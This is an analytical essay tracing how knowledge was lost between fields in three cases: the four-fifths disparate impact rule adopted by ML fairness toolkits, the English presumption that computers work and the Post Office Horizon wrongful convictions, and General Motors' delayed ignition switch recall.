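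Fairlearn, which Watkins and colleagues praised for avoiding the mistake, accounted for 58% of the more than 600,000 combined downloads they cited as a reason for alarm. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one team may install a library many times or never run it.

Watkins and colleagues predicted three harms. A company might believe that meeting the four-fifths threshold protects it in court. The threshold might spread to industries and countries whose laws do not recognise it. And developers might think they can cure discrimination by altering data until the ratio exceeds 0.8. Several toolkits help them alter the data with a "disparate impact remover" from the 2015 paper. Watkins and colleagues documented the spread of the threshold, but did not identify a company that lost a case or a person who lost a job because of it.

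The Supreme Court had already shown in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) why the third practice is legally risky. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because Black and Hispanic candidates passed at about half the rate of white candidates, well below four-fifths. The Court ruled that the city had discriminated by race against those who did well. The gap alone was not strong evidence that the city would have lost a disparate impact case, because the exam might have been job-related and the city might have had no better alternative. A company that adjusts its model's decisions by race to reach 0.8 could face a similar claim, although courts might be more lenient about changes it made before anyone applied.

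### Test fairness since the 1960s

The 2015 formula was a small part of what ML researchers could have learned from older work on selection. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) compared ML research with half a century of work on tests in education and hiring. It found that some earlier definitions of fairness were similar or identical to those in ML, and that ML researchers had largely overlooked other insights about what fairness means and how to measure it.

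The psychologist Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that a test is fair if, among people who would succeed in the job, the same share of each group passes. Machine learning researchers proposed the same condition in 2016 under the name "equality of opportunity". Another psychologist, Richard Darlington, had shown in 1971 that several plausible definitions of a fair test usually contradict each other, and machine learning researchers proved related results in 2016.

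Reinventing a definition wastes time but does little damage if the new one is correct. The history of testing could have helped toolkit developers more directly, because it showed that specialists had never been satisfied with any single number.

### Is a crude measure better than none?

A defender of the toolkits could reply that few programmers will ever conduct a disparate impact analysis, which takes lawyers, statisticians and knowledge of the job, but they can compute a ratio in one line of code. A team that discovers its model selects women at half the rate of men has learned something important, however the law classifies the disparity. The agencies adopted a crude rule for much the same reason.

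The ratio also measures the size of a gap, which a significance test does not. With a million applicants in each group, selection rates of 50% and 49.8% differ significantly (z is about 2.8), but few people would call that gap serious. ML systems often make decisions on this scale, so their developers need to know how large a gap is as well as whether chance could explain it.

This is a good defence of calculating the ratio, but a weak one of the name and the pass mark. Fairlearn used an accurate name and suggested no threshold, which did not obviously reduce its use, since it was the most downloaded of the four toolkits with a download count. However, Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for a threshold in Fairlearn, found none and borrowed 80% from AI Fairness 360. People who have to decide whether to release a model want a cut-off, and will probably find one elsewhere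 if the software does not offer it. A toolkit could meet this need better by reporting the ratio with a significance test and listing the questions a lawyer would ask next.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried to make employers use a crude measure, the "impact ratio". Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test them every year and must publish a summary. The auditor calculates the ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two, by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

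This is closer to the federal guidelines than the 2015 formula was, because it uses the group with the highest rate as the reference. The city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a lawsuit.

That possibility gives employers a reason to avoid publishing. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The study could not establish how many of the rest were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. Few of these employers published results even though the measure was simple and compulsory, so the argument that a crude measure will at least get used depends on someone having a reason to use it.

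### Law and software in 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aimed to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the 1978 guidelines were unconstitutional.

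The office argued that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will choose people by race. It cited New Haven as an example. It would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination, and would let an employer defend any practice that rationally serves a valid business purpose. In the guidelines, it singled out the demanding studies employers must do to justify a test, and did not target the four-fifths ratio separately.

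The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson replied that the office had misdescribed how the standard of proof works and misread the statute, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The New Haven case supports the office's worry about incentives, but the 1991 provision does not mention intent, so a court would have to read an intent requirement into it. Crowell & Moring points out that the opinion does not have the force of law.

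Agencies have nevertheless acted on the new policy. The federal personnel office, OPM, removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations. According to the law firm Ogletree, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the agency's interpretive guidelines from January 2027. The EEOC also proposed to drop the requirement that employers keep records of selection by race and sex, which are needed to calculate the ratio.

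Neither change would repeal Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact cases, and Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026) notes that an agency cannot remove liability that Congress put in the statute. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows argues that this liability matters more as employers adopt AI, and calls civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring to account.

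Fairness software has changed less than the law. Fairlearn's user guide has added a section headed "The Four Fifths Rule: Often Misapplied", so the lawyers' objection has reached some programmers, but AI Fairness 360 still uses the name "disparate impact" for its ratio. Feldman and colleagues published their formula 37 years after the exceptions to the rule appeared in print, and Watkins and colleagues traced what the formula had left out seven years later. If the EEOC completes its plan, some programs will be recommending a threshold that the agency has abandoned.

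## The Post Office Horizon convictions and the presumption that computers work

English lawyers changed the law on computer evidence in the 1990s but left out most of what their technical sources recommended, much as programmers later left out the exceptions when they borrowed the four-fifths rule from law. Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it was not. The Post Office relied on this presumption to prosecute hundreds of subpostmasters, the people who ran its branches, for theft and fraud. Its evidence came from Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that sometimes showed losses that had never happened.

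### Section 69 and its repeal

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer document in a criminal trial as evidence of the facts in it had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking it was inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. They also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the time, or that any fault had not affected the document.

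Judges soon made this test easy to pass. *The Law Commission and section 69* (Christie, 2023), by a software testing consultant, describes a 1992 case in which the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's computerised tills. Lord Griffiths said an expert would very rarely be necessary. Michael Turner, a forensic computer examiner, protested in letters to the trade press that courts would now believe anything a computer had printed.

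The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, proposed in 1995 that Parliament repeal section 69, and confirmed this in a 1997 report. It argued that the section did not address the main cause of error, people entering wrong data. It also argued that computers were becoming too complicated for anyone to certify, and that a person who received a printout from someone else's machine could not vouch for that machine. In one five-week trial, the court spent 15 to 20 hours hearing evidence about whether the prosecution had satisfied section 69.

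The Commission did not propose a replacement. Courts would fall back on an older rule, made by judges, that they already applied to speedometers and traffic lights. Under this "rebuttable presumption", a court accepts that a mechanical instrument was in order at the relevant time unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer had worked. The Commission saw that a defendant might know nothing about the machine, and expected courts to ask for "very little" evidence from someone in that position.

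The Commission listed the Post Office among five organisations that had complained about section 69. In its July 1995 submission, the Post Office explained that a subpostmaster was often the only person who used a branch's computer, and so often the only witness who could give the evidence the section required. If the subpostmaster was the defendant, the Post Office might be unable to prove its case. The Post Office assumed that a person who used a computer could tell whether it was working.

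A House of Commons committee considered the repeal in June 1999. The minister, Paul Boateng, repeated the Commission's reasons and joked that only an eight-year-old could reliably explain how a home computer worked. The committee agreed to the clause without questioning the reasoning. The repeal took effect on 14 April 2000, the year after the Post Office introduced Horizon.

### What the Commission's experts had written

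Christie checked the works the Commission had cited on computers and found that all of them contradicted its recommendation. The clearest example is by Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor and the Commission's only authority for the claim that section 69 missed the main cause of error. Tapper had written in 1991 that most computer error is "either immediately detectable" or comes from wrong data. He was discussing a different law, on civil cases, which he called "extraordinarily lax" because it admitted computer records even when the person who supplied the information could not have known whether it was true. The Commission used his sentence to justify removing a check, although Tapper saw wrong data as a reason for courts to be stricter.

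The Commission also cited a 1993 article in which Tapper pointed out that people who receive a document cannot vouch for the computer that produced it. This was another complaint about civil cases, and in the same article Tapper called the result of the criminal rules "satisfactory".

The Commission supported its point about complexity by quoting Stephen Castell, who had written two reports for the Treasury on computer evidence. Castell wanted the government to consider repealing section 69, but he wrote that this "should not be in isolation". He also wanted an official body to set standards for designing, securing and managing computer systems, so that courts would have some reason to trust their output. Christie compares the Commission to a shopkeeper who is advised to replace weak locks with better ones, but simply removes the locks.

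The third source was *The Computer in Court* (1982), by Alistair Kelman, a barrister who had trained as an engineer, and Richard Sizer of the British Computer Society. They pointed out that a manager's testimony that a large system was working properly is only an opinion. They proposed a longer sworn statement in seven parts, describing, among other things, how developers had tested the software, how they logged changes to it, and how the system produced the printout. Kelman publicly opposed the repeal in 1998.

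These writers distinguished between admissibility, whether a court may consider evidence, and reliability, whether the court should believe it. They wanted courts to worry less about admissibility and more about reliability. The Commission relaxed the admissibility rule but put nothing in place to test reliability. It also thought of computers as machines like the breathalyser, and its report mentions drink-driving evidence eight times and software once.

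The evidence that the Commission misread Castell and Kelman is strong, because Christie quotes the original passages at length and both men told him that it had misrepresented them. Christie also concludes that the Commission wanted section 69 repealed from the start and chose quotations to support that. This is harder to establish, because lawyers who did not understand the difference between hardware and software could have made the same mistakes honestly. The Commission was also right that section 69 worked badly.

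### How software fails

In *The Law Commission presumption concerning the dependability of computer evidence*, four specialists in software reliability (Ladkin, Littlewood and colleagues, 2020) argued that neither rule matches how software behaves. Section 69 required proof that almost nobody could give. To prove that a program always works correctly, developers have to use mathematical methods while writing it, and few do so outside fields such as aircraft control. Even a correct program can go wrong if someone changes the hardware it runs on.

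The presumption wrongly treats a large accounting system like a speedometer. Simple devices mostly fail in ways that people notice or can check by other means, such as a blood test after a breathalyser reading. Large programs contain many faults that nobody has noticed. Ladkin and colleagues cite figures of one fault per thousand lines of code for world-class safety-critical software and about 30 for commercial software. *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021) says that a system like Horizon has tens of millions of lines. Even at the world-class rate, ten million lines would contain 10,000 faults.

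Most of these faults will seldom or never cause an error. In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published a study of faults in nine of the company's products. About a third of the faults caused a failure only once in every 5,000 years of running, on average. Testers would be very unlikely to find such a fault in a few months. But if 14,000 branches each ran a copy of the program, the fault would cause a failure somewhere almost three times a year.

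A system can therefore be extremely reliable overall and still be wrong in the case before the court. Suppose a system makes one error in every ten million transactions and handles six million transactions a day. It would average 0.6 errors a day, or about 219 a year. A jury might hear that the system is 99.99999% accurate and conclude that the defendant must be lying.

But the jury needs to compare the number of errors with the number of thefts, not with the number of transactions. If each of the 219 errors made a branch appear short of money, and staff stole from 438 other branches in the same year, the software would have caused a third of the 657 shortfalls. These numbers are invented, but Ladkin and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison when everyone agrees that either the software or a person caused a loss. The comparison requires records of past failures, which the owner of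 the system holds.

The prosecutor at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmaster, made this mistake. He conceded that Horizon might have glitches, but told the jury that it ran in 14,000 post offices and handled 14 million transactions a day, so "It has got to work, has it not". If one transaction in ten million went wrong, there would be 511 errors a year. The Post Office could easily survive that many, but a person wrongly accused because of a single error might go to prison, as Misra did.

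### A bug that no branch could see

One Horizon fault, the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, could occur when a subpostmaster found a discrepancy in the branch's accounts and took certain legitimate steps to clear it. Horizon then showed the branch's accounts as balanced, while the Post Office's central system still recorded the discrepancy. For example, a subpostmaster who was £1,000 short might clear the difference and see a balance of zero, but the central record would still show £1,000 missing, and the subpostmaster was liable for it.

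Nothing on the screen would have made the subpostmaster suspicious. To discover the bug, someone had to compare the branch's figures with the central ones, and defendants had no access to the central system. They could not easily get the relevant documents through the courts either, because judges tend to reject vague requests as "fishing expeditions" and a defendant who did not know what had gone wrong could not make a precise one. Most defendants could not obtain even the "very little" evidence that the Commission had in mind.

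Tracy Felstead, a Post Office employee, was 19 when she stood trial in 2002. Her expert was Michael Turner, who had warned about computer evidence nine years earlier. He wrote a detailed request for Horizon records. At a meeting, the Post Office asked who would pay for them and suggested they would cost £20,000, which Felstead could not afford. Turner did not testify, and Felstead went to prison.

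This was an access barrier, and it affected specialists as well as defendants. In 2006, four years after Felstead's conviction, Kelman wrote that he and Sizer believed nobody in the United Kingdom had yet been wrongly convicted because of inaccurate computer evidence. Although they understood the danger better than almost anyone, they could not see Fujitsu's records.

### What the 2019 judgment changed

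Horizon's failures appear to have caused more than 700 prosecutions, according to Biles (2025) in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence*. Other authorities also prosecuted subpostmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions brought roughly 100 benefits fraud cases with the Post Office's support.

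The evidence about Horizon came out in a civil case that 557 claimants brought against the Post Office, at a cost of tens of millions of pounds. Fujitsu had kept a record of Horizon's faults, called the Known Error Log, since the system began. The Post Office's solicitors first questioned whether the log existed, its barrister then called it irrelevant, and the Post Office finally said it had no power to hand it over. The Post Office disclosed the log in 2018, after the court intervened. In January 2019 it also admitted that Fujitsu's staff could access branch terminals remotely. They had done so since Horizon's early days and kept no records of it until 2010.

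In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused the shortfalls for which the Post Office had blamed its subpostmasters. He listed 29 bugs and found that Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to such errors, and that some had gone undiscovered for years. The body that reviews possible miscarriages of justice then sent an unprecedented number of convictions to the Court of Appeal. In 2021 the court cleared Felstead and 38 others, ruling that they could not have had a fair trial and that prosecuting them had been "an affront to the public conscience". By June 2022 courts had quashed more than 70 convictions (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing most of the rest by statute.

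The judgment did not change the presumption. Bohm and colleagues blame the presumption for widespread injustice, but it is uncertain how many convictions section 69 would have prevented. After the store detective's case, the Post Office could probably have satisfied many courts by calling a manager who said that Horizon was working. But the Post Office itself said in a 1995 submission that section 69 might cause some prosecutions to fail. Section 69 would also have required the Post Office to produce a certificate or a witness to show that the computer had worked, giving the defence something specific to challenge.

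### The case for keeping the presumption

The government's main objection to reversing the presumption is that computers now produce evidence in a large share of criminal cases. In *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the Ministry of Justice warned that if Parliament brought back section 69, it could apply to the text messages, emails and social media posts that are common in prosecutions for fraud and rape. A prosecutor might have to show that a victim's phone was working properly before a jury could read a threat sent to it, or that a phone company's database was working properly before using its call records. Defendants with no real doubts about the evidence could use these requirements to delay a trial.

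The government has also argued that the Horizon convictions resulted from the Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew, not from the presumption. Prosecutors already have a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. If the Post Office had handed over the error log, defendants could have used it to rebut the presumption.

The first objection is strong against a blanket rule, but critics of the presumption mostly want a narrower one. Ladkin and colleagues want courts to ask how likely it is that a computer error affected the particular piece of evidence. A software fault is very unlikely to produce a long, coherent email exchange, but it could easily produce one wrong number in a spreadsheet. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, similarly distinguishes the direct output of a computer process from a recording of something a person did. Database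 printouts are harder to classify, because a person may have typed the entries while the software calculated the totals.

The critics agree that disclosure failed, but the presumption made the failure easier. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must look at its error records. The presumption removes that need and leaves the prosecutor with a reason not to look, since the records could only help the defence. This incentive barrier lasted 18 years despite a general duty to disclose.

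### A two-stage alternative

Marshall and colleagues proposed a procedure that would apply when someone challenges computer evidence on reasonable grounds. In the first stage, the party relying on the evidence would search for and hand over a standard set of documents:

- records of known bugs and what the developers did about them;
- security standards, including who could get into the system;
- audits of the system and how its owner managed it;
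- evidence that staff kept proper records of errors and changes.

The challenger would not have to say which fault they suspected. For ordinary commercial software, identifying the version and providing the supplier's published release notes would be enough.

The case would move to the second stage only if these documents showed a worrying number of faults, a specific fault that might matter, or poor control over the system. The party relying on the evidence would then have to prove that none of these problems affected it. In Felstead's case, the Post Office would have had to produce Fujitsu's error records at the start, without asking Felstead, who was a teenager, for £20,000.

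The proposal answers most of the objection about texts, because few people would have reasonable grounds to say that a phone had produced a false message. What counts as reasonable grounds is less clear in a case like Misra's, where a subpostmaster might be able to say only that money was missing and she had not taken it. The procedure would have to accept this as enough. The procedure also depends on honest disclosure, and the Post Office questioned whether its most important document existed. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards might not have prevented every wrongful conviction.

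The critics are not entirely independent. Christie, Ladkin, Littlewood, Thimbleby and Thomas all signed the two-stage proposal, and its lead author, the barrister Paul Marshall, represented Felstead. But other specialists have reached similar conclusions. According to Computer Weekly, BCS, the professional body for computing, told the government that rebutting the presumption is "exceptionally difficult". PROBabLE Futures considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated.

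### The reform debate of 2025 and 2026

In May 2022, after the Court of Appeal had cleared Felstead, a justice minister told Parliament that the government had "no plans to review the presumption". A new government opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025, which closed that April. It suggested that any reform should cover output generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. Reform would exclude breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as messages and photographs. The Law Commission had used the breathalyser as its model of a computer, so the government had at least accepted that Horizon was a different kind of system.

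On 11 February 2026, during the House of Lords debate on the Victims and Courts Bill, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti moved an amendment to bring back section 69. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* records her argument that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, and that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's "black box". She added that AI and deepfakes made it even more dangerous to presume that computer evidence was reliable. Her co-signatories included James Arbuthnot, a Conservative, and Kevan Jones, now Lord Beamish, who had both campaigned for the subpostmasters for years.

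The amendment was simple, but it would have revived a rule that Ladkin and colleagues considered impractical, and it was open to the government's objection about texts. The two-stage procedure would have been a better model. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister, Baroness Levitt, replied. Chakrabarti said Levitt had hinted at a compromise, partly out of concern about cases where computer evidence is the only or deciding evidence.

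Chakrabarti raised computer evidence again on 10 March, with a new amendment at the bill's report stage in the Lords. In the same debate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Beamish complained that the "absurdity" of presuming computer evidence to be reliable would remain. He asked Levitt to pursue the matter through the criminal and civil procedure rules. The bill became law on 29 April, as UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* (2026) shows, but the presumption remained in force.

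English law still treats a computer as reliable until someone produces evidence that it was not, 31 years after the Law Commission first quoted experts who had recommended better safeguards. Changing this may not require another Act, because Marshall and colleagues designed their procedure so that courts could adopt it through their own rules. In September 2026, 17 months after its call for evidence closed, the government was still promising on its website to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

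## The General Motors ignition switch

As with Horizon's faults, a civil lawsuit exposed the dangerous ignition switch that General Motors (GM) had put in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars. GM's engineers and lawyers each knew part of the explanation for years before the company began to recall the cars in February 2014. The board then hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and collected more than 41 million documents in under three months. Critics had a reason to doubt his independence because his law firm was also GM's outside counsel (Insurance Journal, 2014).

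### A stall that switched off the airbags

The ignition key has a "run" position for driving and an "accessory" position, which powers things like the radio while the engine is off. The switch has to resist turning strongly enough to hold the key in "run". GM's switch took less torque, or turning force, to move than the company's own specification required, so a driver's knee, a bump in the road or a heavy key ring could turn the key to "accessory". The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags lost power.

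The fault could therefore cause a crash and also disable the airbags. For example, if a car drifted off the road at 50 mph and bounced across a ditch, the jolt could turn the key, and the airbags would not deploy when the car hit a tree a second later.

Tests of a prototype showed the low torque before production began in 2002, but the engineer in charge, Ray DeGiorgio, approved the switch anyway, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). The head of Delphi, which made the switch, said the reason was that GM had wanted a switch that turned smoothly and had originally described the torque figure as a "target". His testimony is in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2015), the record of a July 2014 hearing.

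### "Customer convenience"

Drivers and GM's own staff reported stalls as soon as the cars went on sale. Valukas told the Senate that the engineers who investigated in 2004 and 2005 knew the switch caused the stalls, but did not know that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). One engineer classified the first Cobalt report as a matter of customer convenience, and the committees above him accepted that classification.

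Because GM had classified the problem as an inconvenience rather than a safety defect, the committees did not have to fix it and could weigh it against the cost of a fix. They turned down even a change to the head of the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car.

*Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) quotes a notice that GM sent its dealers in February 2005. In it, GM identified the low torque, mentioned a possible "stall" and asked dealers to tell customers to take unessential items off their key chains. GM did not send the notice to customers. The next month, engineers presented a committee with two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself.

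The engineers underestimated the danger because they did not know about the airbags, but a stall at speed is dangerous even if the airbags work. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, pointed out in a letter to Valukas that GM had lost a federal case on this question in the 1970s. In May 2004, GM also recalled some of its larger vehicles because an electrical fault could make them stall. During the investigation of that fault, NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, presented a survey in which all 76 owners called stalling a safety hazard. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told the Senate that the whole industry had viewed stalling by itself differently at the time. Her claim is hard to accept because the Center counted 300 stalling recalls by other manufacturers.

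Staff also had reasons to keep quiet. Courtland Kelley, a GM inspector, sued the company in 2003, alleging that it was slow to deal with dangerous faults in other vehicles. A court dismissed the case, and he ended up in a post with no duties, according to court papers described in a magazine article in the Senate record. His successor, Steven Oakley, told Valukas's team that Kelley's experience had made him afraid to insist on safety concerns about the Cobalt. Oakley did put the word "stall" in a draft bulletin because he knew it would attract attention, but GM's product investigators removed it.

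### Two switches with one part number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch with a stronger spring. This fixed the problem in new cars, but he kept the old part number, so GM's records did not distinguish the new switch from the old one.

Investigators later noticed that airbags failed far more often in Cobalts built before the 2008 model year. A weak switch would have explained the failures, but according to the records the switch had never changed, so it seemed unable to explain why later cars did better. When safety engineers asked DeGiorgio, he told them he had not changed the switch.

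Delphi's chief executive testified that keeping the same part number after a change was normal. The company made about 120,000 engineering changes in 2013, and only about 40% of them led to a new number. Keeping the number is reasonable if the change makes no difference to how the part works, but the change to the ignition switch determined whether a car could stall.

### The trooper's report

On 24 October 2006 a Cobalt left the road in Wisconsin and crashed, killing Natasha Weigel and Amy Rademaker. Keith Young, a state trooper, reported that the front airbags had not deployed and that the switch seemed to have moved from "run" to "accessory" before the impact, a connection GM had not made. His report also cited similar cases and GM's notice to dealers.

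GM's legal department had the report by February 2007. The company's claims administrator put it in a "rumor file", where ordinary searches would not find it. A paralegal sent a copy to NHTSA that year. Valukas told the Senate that, according to a forensic check, nobody else in the legal department opened it until 2014.

Gay Kent, an engineering manager who headed product investigations at GM, may also have had the trooper's report. The Center for Auto Safety noted that she answered NHTSA's inquiry about the crash in June 2007, and found no sign that Valukas's team had asked whether she read the report. This is a serious omission, because if she did, the explanation had reached the engineers almost seven years before the recall.

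NHTSA also failed to act on the same information. In 2006 and 2007, its own contractors reported on two fatal Cobalt crashes, and both reports described switches that had turned off and airbags that had not deployed.

### What the lawyers knew

GM's lawyers began to see claims from these crashes in 2006. Some sat with engineers on the committees that decided which cases to settle, so they regularly read about Cobalts whose airbags had failed. Outside counsel warned the company in October 2010, July 2011, April 2012 and April 2013 that a jury might award punitive damages. The general counsel, Michael Millikin, testified that he first heard of the defect in February 2014. The board of directors had not heard about the warnings either.

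Some of the lawyers asked why there had been no recall and heard that the engineers were "acutely aware" of the problem, as the legal scholar W. Bradley Wendel recounts in Jotwell. Wendel suggests that the lawyers confused two roles. A lawyer defending a claim is finished when the case ends, but a lawyer advising the company should also check that somebody has dealt with the hazard.

Evan Slavitt, the general counsel of another company, defended GM's lawyers in ACC Docket's *A Failure to Start*. He argued that Valukas wrote with hindsight and never showed that the lawyers could have noticed a trend among all the other claims GM received. Slavitt invented a series of yearly claims for one part, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12, which he thinks could be random. A standard test for trend gives a z of about 2.6, so a part with a constant rate of claims would show a rise this steep only about once in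 200 times. But a car has hundreds of parts, and a lawyer who watched them all would see a few false alarms like this. Claims also rise when more of the cars are on the road.

The trooper had explained the failure from a single crash, so the lawyers did not need to spot a trend, which Slavitt rightly says they could easily have missed. He also says that in-house lawyers learn to discount warnings about punitive damages because outside counsel give them so often. The warnings in this case were more specific than most and concerned GM's failure, over many years, to deal with a problem it knew about. Slavitt agrees that lawyers should pass experts' reports on to a company's engineers.

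### The switches taken apart

Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her family sued GM. An expert working for the family's lawyer took apart an old switch and a newer one and compared them, which GM's investigators had not done in years of work. In April 2013 the lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with the difference while he was under oath. GM took another ten months to recall the Cobalt.

Valukas attributed the delay to incompetence and a lack of urgency. Barra described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting agrees to a plan and nobody carries it out. This explanation fits the earlier years better than the last two. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, GM staff, including some supervisors and lawyers, knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags. GM took about 20 months to report the defect, although the law allowed five days. Staff kept the investigation "offline", outside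 the normal recall process, while dealers sold used cars with certification that their ignition systems met safety standards. In 2015 GM admitted misleading NHTSA and consumers and agreed to pay $900 million, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

The explanation was in GM's files for seven years before the recall, and the delay had several causes. The label "customer convenience" was a meaning barrier, and the part number and the rumor file were access barriers inside one company. By 2012 the main barrier was incentive.

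### Counting the cars and the dead

The first recall notice, on 7 February 2014, covered 619,122 cars, according to NHTSA's settlement with GM (NHTSA, 2014). The total later reached 2.59 million (PropertyCasualty360, 2015).

In 2014 GM acknowledged at least 13 deaths and more than 50 crashes, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). The company set up a compensation fund run by an independent lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg. By June 2015 the fund had accepted 114 death claims and 229 injury claims, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), and its count of deaths later rose to 124. GM still acknowledged only 15 deaths in September 2015.

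The gap exists partly because GM and the fund counted different people as victims. Feinberg accepted claims for pedestrians, back-seat passengers and people in other cars, regardless of whether the driver had been speeding or drunk. One family from the Wisconsin crash said GM had left their daughter out of its count because she was in the back, where there was no airbag. The fund's figure is the better guide to how many people the switch killed, since a stalled car can kill someone who never had an airbag.

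### How lawsuits release and bury safety knowledge

Melton's case depended on discovery, the stage before an American trial when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. Discovery gives outsiders access to a company's files, and a plaintiff's lawyer has a reason to search them because finding a defect may win the case. A GM investigator who found one could expect to face committees and perhaps the same treatment as Kelley.

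Legal discovery had embarrassed GM before. In *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability*, Jennings and Trautman describe a 1973 memo by a GM engineer, Edward Ivey, who valued each death in a fuel-tank fire at $200,000 and put the cost of such deaths at $2.40 a car. A GM lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that it was potentially among the most damaging documents the company could ever have to produce. Until the lawyer's note came out in a Florida case in 1998, GM maintained that the memo reflected only Ivey's own thinking. The jury in that case awarded $33 million to the family of a boy who had burned to death.

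A company can respond to this risk by making safer cars or by writing less down. Some GM employees told Valukas's team that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers did not want them to. Valukas found no such order and concluded that the rule had "reached the status of an urban myth that was followed". GM did advise staff to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter" and "defect" with "does not perform to design", according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* Discovery can therefore make a company's records less useful to its own staff, since an engineer who searched the files for "defect" would miss a report that followed this advice.

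Evidence uncovered in discovery often stays secret. In a confidential settlement, the injured person takes the money and agrees not to talk. A court can also issue a protective order, which bars the parties from sharing certain documents. GM settled cases over these cars from 2005 and insisted on secrecy, according to MPR News' *GM recall* (2014). The next family's lawyer then had to start again. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually accept secrecy because their duty is to their client, who may need the money, and not to other drivers of the same car.

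Other companies have done the same. Firestone quietly settled lawsuits over its tyres and recalled 6.5 million of them in 2000 only after details leaked from a court file, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court-Sanctioned Secrets Can Kill*. Reuters examined some of the largest product cases in federal courts over 20 years and found 55 in which judges had sealed information about public health and safety. Only three of those had protective orders that specifically allowed certain kinds of sharing, according to Claims Journal. Stanford Law School's *The Litigation Transparency Project* reviewed 300 protective orders and found that judges had approved more than three-quarters without substantial changes. These figures show that judges seldom question secrecy, but they don't measure how many injuries it causes.

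Secrecy also has legitimate uses, such as protecting medical records and trade secrets, and some victims want privacy. A reasonable compromise is to let the parties give safety information to a regulator while keeping it from the public. NHTSA (2015) proposed guidance along these lines, arguing that settlement terms withholding such information from the agency are contrary to the federal rules on discovery. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Identifies Best Practices Regarding Confidentiality Provisions in Settlement Agreements* notes that the guidance is not binding but includes sample wording for parties to use. The guidance appears to have had some effect, since in six vehicle-defect lawsuits that Bloomberg Law examined, every car maker agreed to allow at least some disclosure to regulators.

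This would not have been enough for the Cobalt, because NHTSA already had the trooper's report and did nothing with it. Publishing such documents would also let other investigators and drivers see them. Montana Public Radio explained that a 2014 bill, the Sunshine in Litigation Act, would have stopped federal judges from sealing information relevant to public safety unless a specific and substantial interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest.

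### What Valukas left out and what GM changed

The Center for Auto Safety complained mainly that Valukas had barely looked at 2,039 reports of deaths and injuries that GM had filed with NHTSA about the recalled models. Many of these crashes probably had nothing to do with the switch, but finding out required reading the reports. NHTSA's reporting system had no code for ignition switches, so GM filed Melton's death under "Unknown". *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) also asked who had chosen the weaker switch in 2001, when the safer design that GM adopted in 2006 already existed.

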